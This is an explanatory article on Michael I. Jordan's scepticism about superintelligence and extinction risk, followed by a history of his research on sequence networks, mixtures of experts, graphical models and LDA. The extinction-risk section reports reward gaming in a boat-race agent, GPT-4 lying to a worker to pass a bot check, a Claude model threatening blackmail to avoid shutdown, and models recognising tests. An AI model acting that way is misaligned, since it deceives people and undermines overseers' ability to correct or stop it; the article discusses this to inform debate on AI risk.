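# Michael I. Jordan on AGI, superintelligence and extinction risk

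## Who Michael I. Jordan is and what he disputes

Michael I. Jordan is an American computer scientist and statistician, and one of the best-known researchers to reject talk of superhuman machines and of human extinction by artificial intelligence (AI). He was born in Aberdeen, Maryland, in 1956 and received his doctorate in cognitive science from the University of California, San Diego, in 1985. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1988 to 1998, then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, where he is now professor emeritus. His research shifted from models of the mind to statistical methods that many AI systems now use. According to the Spanish BBVA Foundation, which gave him a Frontiers of Knowledge award, he heads a chair in markets and machine learning in Paris at Inria, France's national institute for computing research. In 2016 the journal *Science*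 reported on a ranking that listed him as the most influential computer scientist.

People have repeated that ranking ever since, usually attributing it to *Science* itself. It came from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers that the Allen Institute for AI had launched a few months earlier. EdTech Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Spotlights Academia’s Dominant Player* (2016) explained that the tool considered the context and recency of citations as well as their number. It credited Jordan with 1,294 "highly influential" citations and 87,266 citations in all. Jordan liked the approach but thought the tool would have to prove itself over time before researchers fully trusted its rankings. The figures measure how much other scientists have drawn on his papers. They are a reason to consider his views on where AI is going, but they don't show that he is right, since researchers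 of similar standing disagree with him, including Yoshua Bengio, who once did postdoctoral work under him.

### The terms of the dispute

Machine learning (ML) uses algorithms that adjust themselves to data in order to make predictions or decisions. To build a spam filter this way, a programmer supplies thousands of messages already sorted into spam and ordinary mail, and the algorithm finds the features that separate them, so the programmer doesn't have to write a list of suspicious words.

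A neural network is an ML system made of many simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a new signal. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can give useful answers on examples outside the training data.

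A large language model (LLM) is a very large predictive model, in practice a neural network, trained first on human text. LLMs are the basis of today's chatbots and of agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, places LLMs squarely in the ML tradition. He writes that the training methods were familiar and that the main novelty was the use of enormous quantities of human language as data. In his account, the models' fluency brought the old term "AI" back into fashion.

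Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and there is no agreed test for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses a more modest term, "general-purpose AI", for any system that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as current LLMs already can. It describes the abilities of such systems as "jagged" because in early 2026 leading models answered expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Such uneven abilities are hard to place on a single scale of intelligence.

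Superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word common, says it must greatly exceed human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The latter includes cases where people survive but permanently lose any say over their future.

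Even people who accept these definitions apply them differently. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 160 years old, found with the company's model Claude. According to Zoom Tech's French podcast *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, Elon Musk responded two days later by writing of entering the singularity, the supposed point at which technical progress accelerates beyond control. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, answered, without disputing the proof, that present systems still cannot do some physical and practical tasks that a child picks up naturally.

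### The argument for extinction risk

The case that Jordan rejects has prominent backers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called, in a single sentence, for the world to give preventing human extinction by AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, lists among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no reasons. Its supporters differ over details (Hinton stresses how quickly copies of a model can pool what they learn), but most versions of the argument have four steps.

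1. Machines may come to exceed people at nearly every intellectual task. Steady progress could bring this about. A faster route is that AI systems take over AI research and each generation helps to build a better one, a possibility that the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

2. Training may give such machines aims other than those their developers intended. An "aim" here is whatever outcome the system's behaviour reliably works towards, and the word implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. Developers reward what they can measure, and the measure can come apart from the intention. The difficulty of making the two coincide is the alignment problem.

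3. Such aims can give a machine reason to resist correction. A system that someone has switched off or altered will not bring about the outcome it was working towards. For a very wide range of aims, then, staying in operation and gathering resources are useful intermediate goals.

4. People could then lose control. If the machine is better than they are at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, their attempts to stop it may fail.

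Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent system told to make paper clips. It takes resources from everything else and treats people as a threat because they would want to stop it. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows that the argument doesn't require the machine to be malicious or to become conscious. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from a Washington research institute, describes AI models as tools without purposes of their own but still treats the alignment problem as serious, because a powerful tool with a badly specified task is dangerous.

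The second step has the most evidence. Brookings describes a system trained to collect points in a computer boat race. It learned to go round in circles picking up points and never finished the course. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, hired a human worker to get past a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to have poor eyesight. The researchers had not told it to lie. There are also hints of the third step. In Anthropic's tests, a Claude model sometimes threatened to expose a man's affair if he shut it down before it had finished its work. These are small cases, and the people running the tests remained in charge throughout.

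The evidence for the fourth step is thinner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda for safety research, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". It finds that today's systems use some control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios, but treats this as evidence about components, not as a sign that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Tests may also miss problems. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

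Many accounts skip the step from losing control of AI to human extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways, and observes that writers often imply that one leads to the other without explaining how. In Bostrom's story, competition for resources leads from loss of control to extinction, but other outcomes are possible. People might survive under arrangements they could no longer change, which would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

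The strength of the argument depends on how likely each link is, given the ones before it. If the step to extinction counts as a fifth link and each link has an even chance, the whole chain has a probability of about 3 percent. If each has a nine in ten chance, the figure is about 59 percent. Nobody has measured these numbers, and the example only shows how far apart two people with reasonable-sounding estimates can end up. A critic can bring the total close to zero by showing that a single link is very unlikely, but a defender can concede a good deal at every link and still be left with a risk that most people would want someone to work on.

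AI could also lead to disaster in ways that don't follow the four steps. The Singapore document mentions people deliberately releasing highly independent systems, and AI systems gradually acquiring economic, cultural and political influence until human decisions count for little. An article from The Conversation, Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026), adds biological weapons and nuclear war, and suggests that the most credible danger may lie in unemployment, disinformation and social division. A group that used a chatbot to design a pathogen would not need superintelligence, so even a decisive objection to the four steps would not rule out that danger.

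### Four claims that Jordan makes together

Jordan tends to state his objections in one breath. In the autumn of 2026 he spoke to Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper *Libération*, which suggested to him that he thought the concept of superintelligence absurd. "Not absurd", Jordan answered, but "a science-fiction term". The phrase is vivid and hard to pin down. It could mean that the word is a bad one, that the machine is a long way off, or that nobody need fear it. Adding his complaint about the effect of such talk on everyone else gives four claims:

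- The words are misleading.
- The capability is far off.
- The danger is not credible.
- The talk distracts from better work.

Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence, and people can hold some without the others. A July 2025 Brookings piece, for instance, argued that superintelligence was remote and that policymakers had more urgent problems, but accepted that building it without solving alignment would be extremely risky. The piece agrees with Jordan that superintelligence is far off and a distraction, but disagrees with him about the danger.

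Of the four, Jordan's case that the words mislead is the most developed. He argues that "intelligence" makes the individual human mind the standard and hides how much of human intelligence is social. He also argues that an LLM can be compared to a culture as fairly as to a person, since its answers draw on the contributions of a vast number of people. He may well be right, and that would be a reason to design different systems, but it doesn't establish what present systems can do. Replacing "superintelligence" in the four steps with "a system that outperforms people at research, persuasion and hacking" leaves the argument unchanged.

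The claim that general intelligence is far off depends on what systems can do now, how fast that is changing and what obstacles remain, so it is the claim most likely to go out of date. Brookings cited a March 2025 report in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, and saw no sign that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. Twenty months after that report, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. A proof in mathematics does not make a machine generally intelligent, but anyone who says at the end of 2026 that general intelligence is far off has to make a new argument and cannot rely on opinions from early 2025. Bengio and colleagues, looking ahead to 2030, found it plausible that progress would slow, continue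 at the same rate or speed up dramatically.

Jordan told Cerf that no step of Hinton's reasoning was credible. That is a stronger position than doubt about the timing, because a distant danger can still be real. Someone could also expect superhuman machines within a few years and still not find the danger credible, because they think developers will learn to give the machines the right aims or institutions will still be able to shut them down. The relevant evidence therefore concerns the later steps of the argument, such as how trained systems behave when their task conflicts with an instruction to stop and whether safeguards hold. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Jordan's criticism of Hinton's reasoning does not address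 that risk.

Jordan does not object to science-fiction topics as an occasional diversion, but he thinks they harm technology, young people and the outlook of whole countries when they become "the dominant discourse". The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel, in *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem* on his podcast in November 2026, describes Jordan as frustrated that the debate has two camps, one eager for ever larger systems and the other afraid that machines will wipe out humanity. Jordan would rather see work on things such as systems that report how uncertain they are and markets that pay people for the data and creative work they supply. Andrew Ng, once his doctoral student, reportedly made a similar complaint in 2015, when he compared worry about existential risk to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

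Whether the risk is real does not settle this claim, because a real risk can get too much attention and a false alarm can be harmless if few people listen. Supporting evidence would show that money, researchers or political effort went to extinction risk and would otherwise have gone to something better. The 2023 statement called for giving extinction risk a place beside pandemics and nuclear war, which would take only a share of attention. Brookings wanted most of the effort to go elsewhere, but thought that work on the misalignment of today's models was worth doing in its own right and might also yield clues to the more distant problem. When the same research serves both purposes, talk of extinction draws less effort away from present problems.

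## From Rumelhart's group to statistical machine learning, 1980s to 2013

Jordan spent several years modelling how people think and act before he criticised the aim of building a machine that thinks as people do. He wrote his doctoral thesis under the psychologist David Rumelhart at the University of California, San Diego, in the group that brought neural networks back into the study of the mind. During the 1990s his work turned towards statistics. Methods from both periods remain in use, and many LLMs contain a version of one he published with Geoffrey Hinton in 1991.

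### The San Diego group

In December 1981 Rumelhart, James McClelland and Hinton decided to work out what networks of simple units could explain about the mind, and write a book about it. They expected this to take six months, but the book took four years. The discussion group they started in January 1982 met twice a week at first. The book, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), lists 14 other members of the group, including Jordan and Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA.

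Parallel distributed processing (PDP), or connectionism, was the 1980s programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple connected units that learn. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton begin *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of the PDP book, by asking what makes people smarter than machines. Computers are quicker and more precise, but people are far better at picking out objects in a natural scene, understanding language and making plans. The classic answer from AI was that computers lacked the right software, but the San Diego group looked to the brain's structure. Brain cells are slow and noisy, whereas a Cray supercomputer could do about 100 million multiplications a second, so Rumelhart and McClelland reasoned that the brain must rely on a great many cells working at once.

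Much of the group's work depended on distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity across many units stands for a thing. Ten on-off units can represent ten objects if each unit stands for one object, but 1,024 if each pattern across the units does. Patterns can also overlap, and similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, so what a network learns about one thing partly carries over to similar things.

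For the first volume, Jordan wrote a chapter of nearly sixty pages on linear algebra, the mathematics of lists and tables of numbers, which is well suited to describing these networks. If a unit receives signals of 1 and 0.5 through weights of 0.4 and −0.2, its total input is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, called the inner product of the list of signals and the list of weights. A layer repeats this calculation for each of its units, which amounts to multiplying the list of signals by a table of weights.

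The same volume contains a chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams on backpropagation, the training method that developers still use for neural networks. Suppose an input of 2 is multiplied by a weight of 3 and then by a weight of 0.5, giving an output of 3 when the correct output is 5. Both weights should rise. The second weight multiplies a signal of 6, so a small increase in it raises the output by six times that increase. A small increase in the first weight is multiplied by the input of 2 and the second weight of 0.5, so it raises the output by an equal amount. The algorithm therefore changes the second weight six times as much as the first. It finds these rates by starting at the output and multiplying backwards along the connections, which lets it adjust units in the middle of a network even though the training data gives no correct output for them.

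### A network that produces sequences

Jordan's doctoral thesis, *The Learning of Representations for Sequential Performance* (1985), and the technical report that followed, *Serial Order* (1986), deal with how people learn to perform actions in the right order, as when they speak or type. Jordan wanted to answer critics of PDP models, who had complained that networks in which everything happens at once could not show interesting sequential behaviour.

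The simplest theory of ordered behaviour links each action to the next. The psychologist Karl Lashley pointed out in 1951 that such a chain cannot handle the same actions in different orders. In the sequence A-B-A-C, one link leads from A to B and another from A to C, and nothing in the chain determines which to follow. Theorists who modelled the brain on the digital computer avoided this problem by supposing that it loads the actions into a list and steps through them. A list can hold any sequence, but a list of separate items does not naturally produce the overlap between real actions. For example, French speakers who say *une sinistre structure* may begin to round their lips for the first vowel of *structure* six consonants early.

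Jordan proposed to keep the system's record of where it is in a sequence separate from the action that it is performing. His network has four groups of units:

- *Plan units* hold a pattern that identifies the sequence and stays the same until the sequence ends. The pattern can be arbitrary, since it works as a label and not as a script.
- *State units* hold a decaying record of past outputs.
- *Hidden units* combine the signals from the plan and state units.
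- *Output units* produce the next action.

After each action, the output units send their values back to the state units, which also keep a fraction of their previous values. If *s*(*t*) is the state at step *t*, *y*(*t*) is the output and *m* is a number between 0 and 1, then

*s*(*t* + 1) = *m* · *s*(*t*) + *y*(*t*).

If *m* = 0.5, A is the output (1, 0), B is the output (0, 1), and the state starts empty, the sequence A-B-A-C runs as follows.

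| Outputs so far | State | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | A |
| A | (1, 0) | B |
| A, B | (0.5, 1) | A |
| A, B, A | (1.25, 0.5) | C |

The state is (1, 0) after the first A and (1.25, 0.5) after the second, because traces of the earlier A and B remain. The network can therefore learn to follow the first state with B and the second with C, which resolves Lashley's difficulty.

The hidden units let the network treat such states differently. In one of Jordan's examples, a network with hand-picked weights has to produce A-A-A-B, where A means that both outputs are on and B that both are off. As A repeats, the sum of the two state values goes from 0 to 2, then 3, then 3.5. A hidden unit with a threshold between 3 and 3.5 stays off for the first three actions, then turns on and switches off both outputs, so the network in effect counts to three without containing a counter.

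In his other simulations, the network learned its weights by backpropagation. One network learned all six orderings of three actions in 334 rounds of training. When Jordan fed the correct outputs back to the state units during training, instead of the network's early mistakes, the network needed only 145. LLM developers use this method, now called teacher forcing, when they train a model to predict each word from the true preceding text.

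Because the record decays, long repeated passages that end differently are hard to learn. With *m* = 0.5, an output from ten steps ago contributes only about 0.2 percent of its original value. Leftover traces can also cause errors. Jordan taught a network to produce A-A-A-B-A once and then let it repeat the sequence. It made an error in the third round because its state at the end of a cycle differed slightly from its state at the beginning. He had to teach it explicitly how to join one cycle to the next.

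For speech, Jordan described each sound by eight features, such as voicing and lip rounding, and left a feature unspecified where a speaker can vary it without changing the sound. A French *s* can be rounded or unrounded. Only the specified features generated errors during training. The network filled in the others with values from nearby sounds, because neighbouring states resemble each other. When it learned *sinistre structure*, lip rounding spread back through the consonants, much as it does in French speakers. No rounding appeared when it learned the made-up *sinistre stricture*, in which the vowel after those consonants is unrounded.

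The theory is attractive because it produces overlap that Jordan had not programmed. But he had chosen which features to leave open, partly from what phoneticians already knew about variation in speech, and he warned that he was not offering a realistic model of speech production. The simulations show that such a mechanism can produce overlapping speech, but they don't show that people have one. Jordan knew of no data that would settle one of his main predictions, that a sound's early influence depends on what comes after it.

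Researchers now call the design a Jordan network. Jeffrey Elman, another member of the San Diego group, later changed it so that the network copies its hidden units into the memory instead of its outputs. This matters because hidden units can hold information that has not yet affected any output. *Graded State Machines*, a study of Elman's version, compares its memory units directly to Jordan's state units. Today's LLMs also take their own outputs as input while generating text, but they use the earlier text itself instead of a fading sum of it.

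### Mixtures of experts

At MIT Jordan worked with Robert Jacobs on systems made of several networks. They wrote the best-known paper from this work, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), with Steven Nowlan and Hinton, who decades later became one of Jordan's main opponents over extinction risk. If one network has to learn several different tasks, the weight changes that help with one task can spoil another. The paper proposes giving the work to several small networks, called experts, and training a further network, the gate, to determine how much weight each expert gets for a given input.

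The gate computes a score *x* for every expert and turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1:

*g*ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ).

With two experts and scores of 2 and 0, the proportions are about 0.88 and 0.12.

Earlier designs measured error by comparing the correct answer with a blend of all the experts' answers. If the correct answer is 10 and two equally weighted experts answer 4 and 16, the blend is 10, so the error is zero and neither expert changes, although both are wrong. Jacobs and colleagues compared each expert's answer with the correct one separately. Experts are then not trained to offset one another's mistakes, and the system tends to assign each case to the expert that handles it best.

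Training needs some way of assigning credit. For each case, the likelihood *L*ᵢ measures how well expert *i* predicted the correct answer; in the 1991 paper it equals exp(−½ × squared error), apart from a constant that cancels out. The expert's responsibility for the case is then

*h*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / Σⱼ *g*ⱼ*L*ⱼ.

Suppose the gate gives two experts 0.5 each and their squared errors are about 0.45 and 3.2, which correspond to likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2. The first expert's responsibility is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the second's is 0.2. This formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. The gate's proportion is the probability before anyone has seen the correct answer, and the responsibility is the probability afterwards.

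The 1991 paper used the responsibilities to scale many small weight changes. In *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (1994), Jordan and Jacobs arranged the experts in a tree, with a gate at every branching point, and trained them by expectation-maximization (EM), a method that statisticians had used since the 1970s for problems with missing information. What is missing here is which expert each case belongs to. The expectation step computes the responsibilities, as above. The maximization step treats them as weights and refits every part of the system:

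- Each expert fits the training cases again, in proportion to its responsibility for them. If an expert that always gives the same answer has responsibility 0.8 for a case whose correct answer is 10 and 0.2 for one whose answer is 20, its new answer is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12.
- The gate moves towards the responsibilities. For the single case with responsibilities of 0.8 and 0.2, its proportions go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2.

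The two steps then repeat. If the likelihoods stayed at 0.8 and 0.2, the first expert's responsibility would rise to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94, in the next round. In practice the experts also improve, which changes the likelihoods. A full round never makes the training data less probable under the model, but the process can settle on a division of labour that is not the best.

The original test used only two acoustic measurements from 75 people saying four vowels, roughly those of *heed*, *hid*, *hod* and *had*. The systems were trained on 50 speakers and tested on the other 25. Each expert could draw only one straight boundary between vowels. One expert typically learned to separate *heed* from *hid* while others concentrated on *hod* and *had*, though nobody had told the system that the vowels fell into these pairs. A system with four experts needed an average of 1,124 passes through the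 data, compared with 2,209 for an ordinary network of similar size. Both got 90 percent of the test cases right.

The experiment therefore showed faster learning but no gain in accuracy. On a harder vowel task, Nowlan and Hinton found in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that mixtures consistently did better on new examples. The speed advantage may be less robust, since cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, a re-implementation of the 1991 test, did not reproduce the twofold gain. It did recover the split between the pairs of vowels, and its average accuracy was higher than that of a comparable single network.

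The idea's largest use came much later. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google, with Hinton as a co-author, placed thousands of experts inside a language model and had the gate activate only a few at a time. In many LLMs today, a gate in each of many layers selects a handful of experts for every token (a word or part of a word), and the computer skips the rest. The model can therefore store far more than it has to compute with at each step. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token.

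These experts are blocks within a network, rather than complete networks like those in the 1991 paper. Developers train them together with the rest of the network by backpropagation, without EM. In the vowel test, all but two or three experts fell out of use, which did no harm. In an LLM, an idle expert wastes expensive memory, so developers adjust the gate to spread the work. The experts also don't necessarily correspond to recognisable subjects. When the French company Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model, it found no obvious pattern by topic.

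### Probability models and what they report about uncertainty

A Jordan network produces only an action. A mixture of experts also computes probabilities, called responsibilities. In the 1990s Jordan became a leading advocate of graphical models, whose main output is such probabilities.

A graphical model is a diagram of variables, with lines between those that directly affect each other and probabilities for each connection. Suppose a car fails to start whenever its battery is dead or its tank is empty, and each fault has an independent 10 percent chance. The car then fails to start 19 percent of the time. When it does, the chance that the battery is dead rises from 10 percent to 10/19, or about 53 percent. If the driver then finds the tank empty, the chance of a dead battery falls back to 10 percent, because the empty tank already explains the failure. A system that uses such a model can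 calculate the probability of each hidden cause and update it with new evidence, including evidence about other variables.

The diagram also greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. A complete table for 20 yes-or-no variables has more than a million entries, but if each variable depends directly on at most three others, 160 probabilities are enough. Anyone can also inspect the diagram and dispute a particular line in it, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network.

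The drawback is the amount of computation the answers require. To find the probability of one hidden cause, a program may have to add up the probabilities of every combination of the others, and 50 yes-or-no causes have more than a quadrillion combinations. Variational inference replaces this sum with a search for a good approximation. Jordan, Zoubin Ghahramani, Tommi Jaakkola and Lawrence Saul explained the approach in *An Introduction to Variational Methods for Graphical Models* (1999).

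Let *x* be the observed data and *z* the hidden variables. The program wants *p*(*z* | *x*), the probability of the hidden variables given the data, but cannot compute it. It chooses a simpler distribution *q*(*z*) that it can handle and relies on the identity

log *p*(*x*) = 𝓛(*q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*(*z* | *x*)).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the approximation is from the true answer and is never negative. The program cannot calculate it directly, but it can calculate 𝓛, the average under *q* of log *p*(*x*, *z*) − log *q*(*z*). Since the left-hand side does not depend on *q*, every increase in 𝓛 reduces the divergence by the same amount. The program can therefore adjust *q* to make 𝓛 as large as possible, which computers do well, instead of calculating an impossible sum.

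This approach is fast, but it can greatly understate uncertainty even when its central estimate is right. The simplest choice of *q* treats the hidden variables as independent. If two of them actually follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.9 and a variance of 1 each, the best approximation of this kind gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Their error bars, which show the range of uncertainty around an estimate, are then less than half as wide as they should be.

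Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Jordan published in 2003 with his doctoral students David Blei and Andrew Ng, applies these tools to collections of documents. It finds themes that run through a collection without anyone labelling them. The model assumes that each document arose in a simple way:

1. Draw the document's mix of topics at random, for instance 75 percent rivers and 25 percent finance. (The Dirichlet distribution is a standard distribution over such mixes.)
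2. For each word, pick a topic according to the mix.
3. Pick the word itself from that topic's list of word probabilities.

Nobody writes documents this way, but the assumption is useful because a program can work backward from the words to the topics and mixes that would make them probable. For example, the word *bank* might appear in a document that is 75 percent about rivers and 25 percent about finance. If *bank* makes up 1 percent of the words in the rivers topic and 2 percent in the finance topic, the chance that this *bank* belongs to rivers is 0.0075 / (0.0075 + 0.005), or 60 percent. If the document is instead 75 percent about finance and 25 percent about rivers, the chance that it belongs to finance is 86 percent. The responsibilities of the two experts are calculated in the same way.

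In LDA, one document can belong to several topics, and the same word can have a different probable topic in different places. The model can also attach a spread to its estimate of a document's mix of topics, which is wider for a short document because there is less evidence. The 2003 paper used variational inference, which tends to make these spreads too narrow. LDA also ignores word order and requires the user to fix the number of topics beforehand. Jordan's later work addressed the need to fix the number of topics. A biography from the computing association USENIX lists Bayesian nonparametric analysis among his interests, a branch of statistics in which the number of groups or topics can grow with the data.

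All these probabilities are correct only if the model's assumptions are. In the car example, the 53 percent is exactly right if the model's two faults are the only possible ones, but it is worthless if the real fault is the starter motor, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. Even so, building these models requires stating the assumptions, and they produce a probability where a simpler system would produce only a prediction.

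By 2013 Jordan's subject had become the analysis of very large data sets. He wrote the introduction to *Frontiers in Massive Data Analysis*, which the US National Research Council published that year. Gomes (2014), in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, took this as a sign of his standing.

### How Jordan explains the change

Jordan discussed the move most directly in a 2021 conversation with Stephen José Hanson, a Rutgers psychologist and brain researcher who had also known Rumelhart (transcript in AIhub's *What is AI?*, 2021). Jordan said that when he left neuroscience and psychology, he had come to see the work as part of "a larger picture" and did not consider it worthless. That picture also included cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of control and communication, and the work of Douglas Engelbart, who built computer tools to extend people's abilities.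 Jordan also described learning as something that economies do as well as brains. He didn't name an event or result that changed his mind, or explain why he chose statistics.

Jordan, who had worked next door to Rumelhart, said that after studying control systems he could see that backpropagation reinvented the chain rule, the calculus rule for multiplying rates of change along a sequence of steps. It also reinvented equations that control engineers had worked out in the 1960s with no interest in the brain. By Jordan's account, Rumelhart was rather embarrassed that the method sent signals backwards, since the brain does not do that, but carried on because it was so promising. Jordan concluded that the group's most important result had nothing to do with brain science.

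His own early work partly supports this. In *Serial Order* he objected that applying backpropagation to a network with feedback would require each unit to store its past activity, which he called "an excessive requirement" for a biological system, and he designed his network to avoid it. So in 1986 he still expected a model to be biologically plausible, and backpropagation already fitted that expectation badly. But his conclusion is too strong, because an interest in the mind led Rumelhart to the method, even though its mathematics doesn't come from the brain. Hanson replied that Rumelhart came to it from a completely different direction, by asking how a parallel system could learn to turn inputs into outputs, and Jordan agreed that Rumelhart's concerns were those of a psychologist.

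According to Schrepel's summary of their conversation in November 2026, Jordan said that he had never aimed to study "intelligence" and that economics, more than ant colonies, had shaped his ideas about how groups achieve more than any one member could. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), an interview from that May, also introduces him as someone who has never thought of himself as an AI researcher.

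Jordan's own papers from the time fit his description fairly well. *Serial Order* is about how people put actions in order, his chapter in the PDP group's book is about mathematics, and neither proposes a general theory of intelligence. The group, however, was interested in AI. Its book opens with the question of why people are smarter than machines, and Rumelhart and McClelland wrote that they were also studying "methods for artificial intelligence". Other people have counted Jordan as an AI researcher. The main American society for AI elected him a fellow in 2002, for work on reasoning under uncertainty and on how people control their movements.

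Jordan has suggested some caution about neat accounts of a career. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Michael I. Jordan*, Fridman recalled that LeCun had called him the Miles Davis of machine learning because he reinvents himself from time to time and leaves his admirers puzzled. Jordan liked the comparison. He said that Davis had a coherent story and that he thought he had one too, but that such a story is both the one a person lived and "the one you think about later". In the same interview, he described his field as large numbers of participants making large numbers of decisions under uncertainty. That description fits his interests at the time of the interview better than his earlier work on a network that learned to pronounce *sinistre structure*.

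## Brain metaphors, big data and the singularity, 2014

By 2014 neural networks were back in fashion under the name of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Jordan publicly gave his opinion of the excitement twice that autumn, first when he answered readers' questions on Reddit on 10 September, and then when the journalist Lee Gomes interviewed him for *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, on 3 October.

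Much of the excitement came from ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each photograph and made an error only if none was right. Nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). In 2012 the only such entry, AlexNet, won with an error rate of 16.4 percent, about ten percentage points better than the runner-up, and by 2014 nearly every entry was a deep network. The winning error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 6.7 percent in 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). In his own Reddit session that November, Hinton counted it a big success that one of his students had moved a deep network for speech recognition into Google's system, according to a summary by KDnuggets, *Geoffrey Hinton talks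 about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014).

### What is neural about a neural network

Jordan liked a good deal of this work. In his main answer on Reddit, which FastML's *Michael Jordan on deep learning* reprints, he was pleased that his old friend LeCun was getting recognition, and he called convolutional networks "just a plain good idea". A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A unit connected to every pixel of a 200-by-200 image needs 40,000 weights, but a detector for a 3-by-3 patch needs nine, which the network can reuse to find an edge anywhere in the image.

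He also welcomed the new name, because to him "deep" meant only layering, which engineers in other fields use routinely. He was less enthusiastic when speaking to Gomes, and described deep learning as largely a rebranding of neural networks. A researcher who blogs as daemonmaker (2014), in *thoughts regarding michael jordan*, objected that the term covers any method that learns several levels of representation, and that neural networks were the best such method so far but had not been shown to be the only possible one.

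Jordan's real quarrel was with the belief that deep learning works because its inventors understand the brain, which he told Gomes was "patently false". Each artificial neuron, he said, is a cartoon: a weighted sum passed through a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line. Statisticians had used the same piece of arithmetic since the 1950s in logistic regression, which had nothing to do with neurons. For two inputs it is

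output = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*))).

If the weighted sum, including *b*, is 0.3, the output is about 0.57, which a statistician could read as a 57 percent chance that a patient has a disease, given two test results. Many newer networks use a simpler nonlinearity that replaces negative sums with zero, but Jordan's comparison still holds.

The comparison shows that the word "neuron" explains nothing about why these systems work, but it doesn't show that they are weak. A single logistic unit cannot detect when exactly one of two signals is on, but three units in two layers can. The first turns on if at least one signal is on, the second if both are, and the third if the first is on and the second is off. A network's abilities depend on how its units are combined, so the simplicity of one unit doesn't show what the whole network can do.

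On Reddit Jordan argued from Rumelhart's turn to backpropagation that researchers should not limit themselves to methods that fit a crude model of the brain. Until then the San Diego group had favoured "neurally plausible" methods such as the Hebb rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. The systems became much more powerful once Rumelhart dropped that constraint.

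Jordan told Gomes that deep networks lacked the brief electrical spikes that real neurons use to communicate and the branching fibres, called dendrites, through which they receive signals. He thought it "pretty clear" that the brain does nothing like backpropagation. The algorithm sends errors back through the same weights that carried the signals forward. Connections between brain cells mostly run one way, so a separate return path would need connections of matching strength. But Jordan also said that nobody knew how neurons learn, and that understanding the deep principles would take decades or even hundreds of years. If scientists know so little, they have better reason to doubt that the brain uses backpropagation than to rule it out.

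Hinton took that more open position. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) reports that he shared Jordan's dislike of the hype but insisted that much of the motivation for deep networks came from looking at the brain. He saw "a small chance" that the brain's cortex uses backpropagation through several layers, and admitted that researchers were probably a long way from knowing. In O'Reilly's *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, he argued that the people who looked to the brain in the 1980s stalled and were laughed at by colleagues, but that without that inspiration they probably would not have gone in the direction that eventually succeeded.

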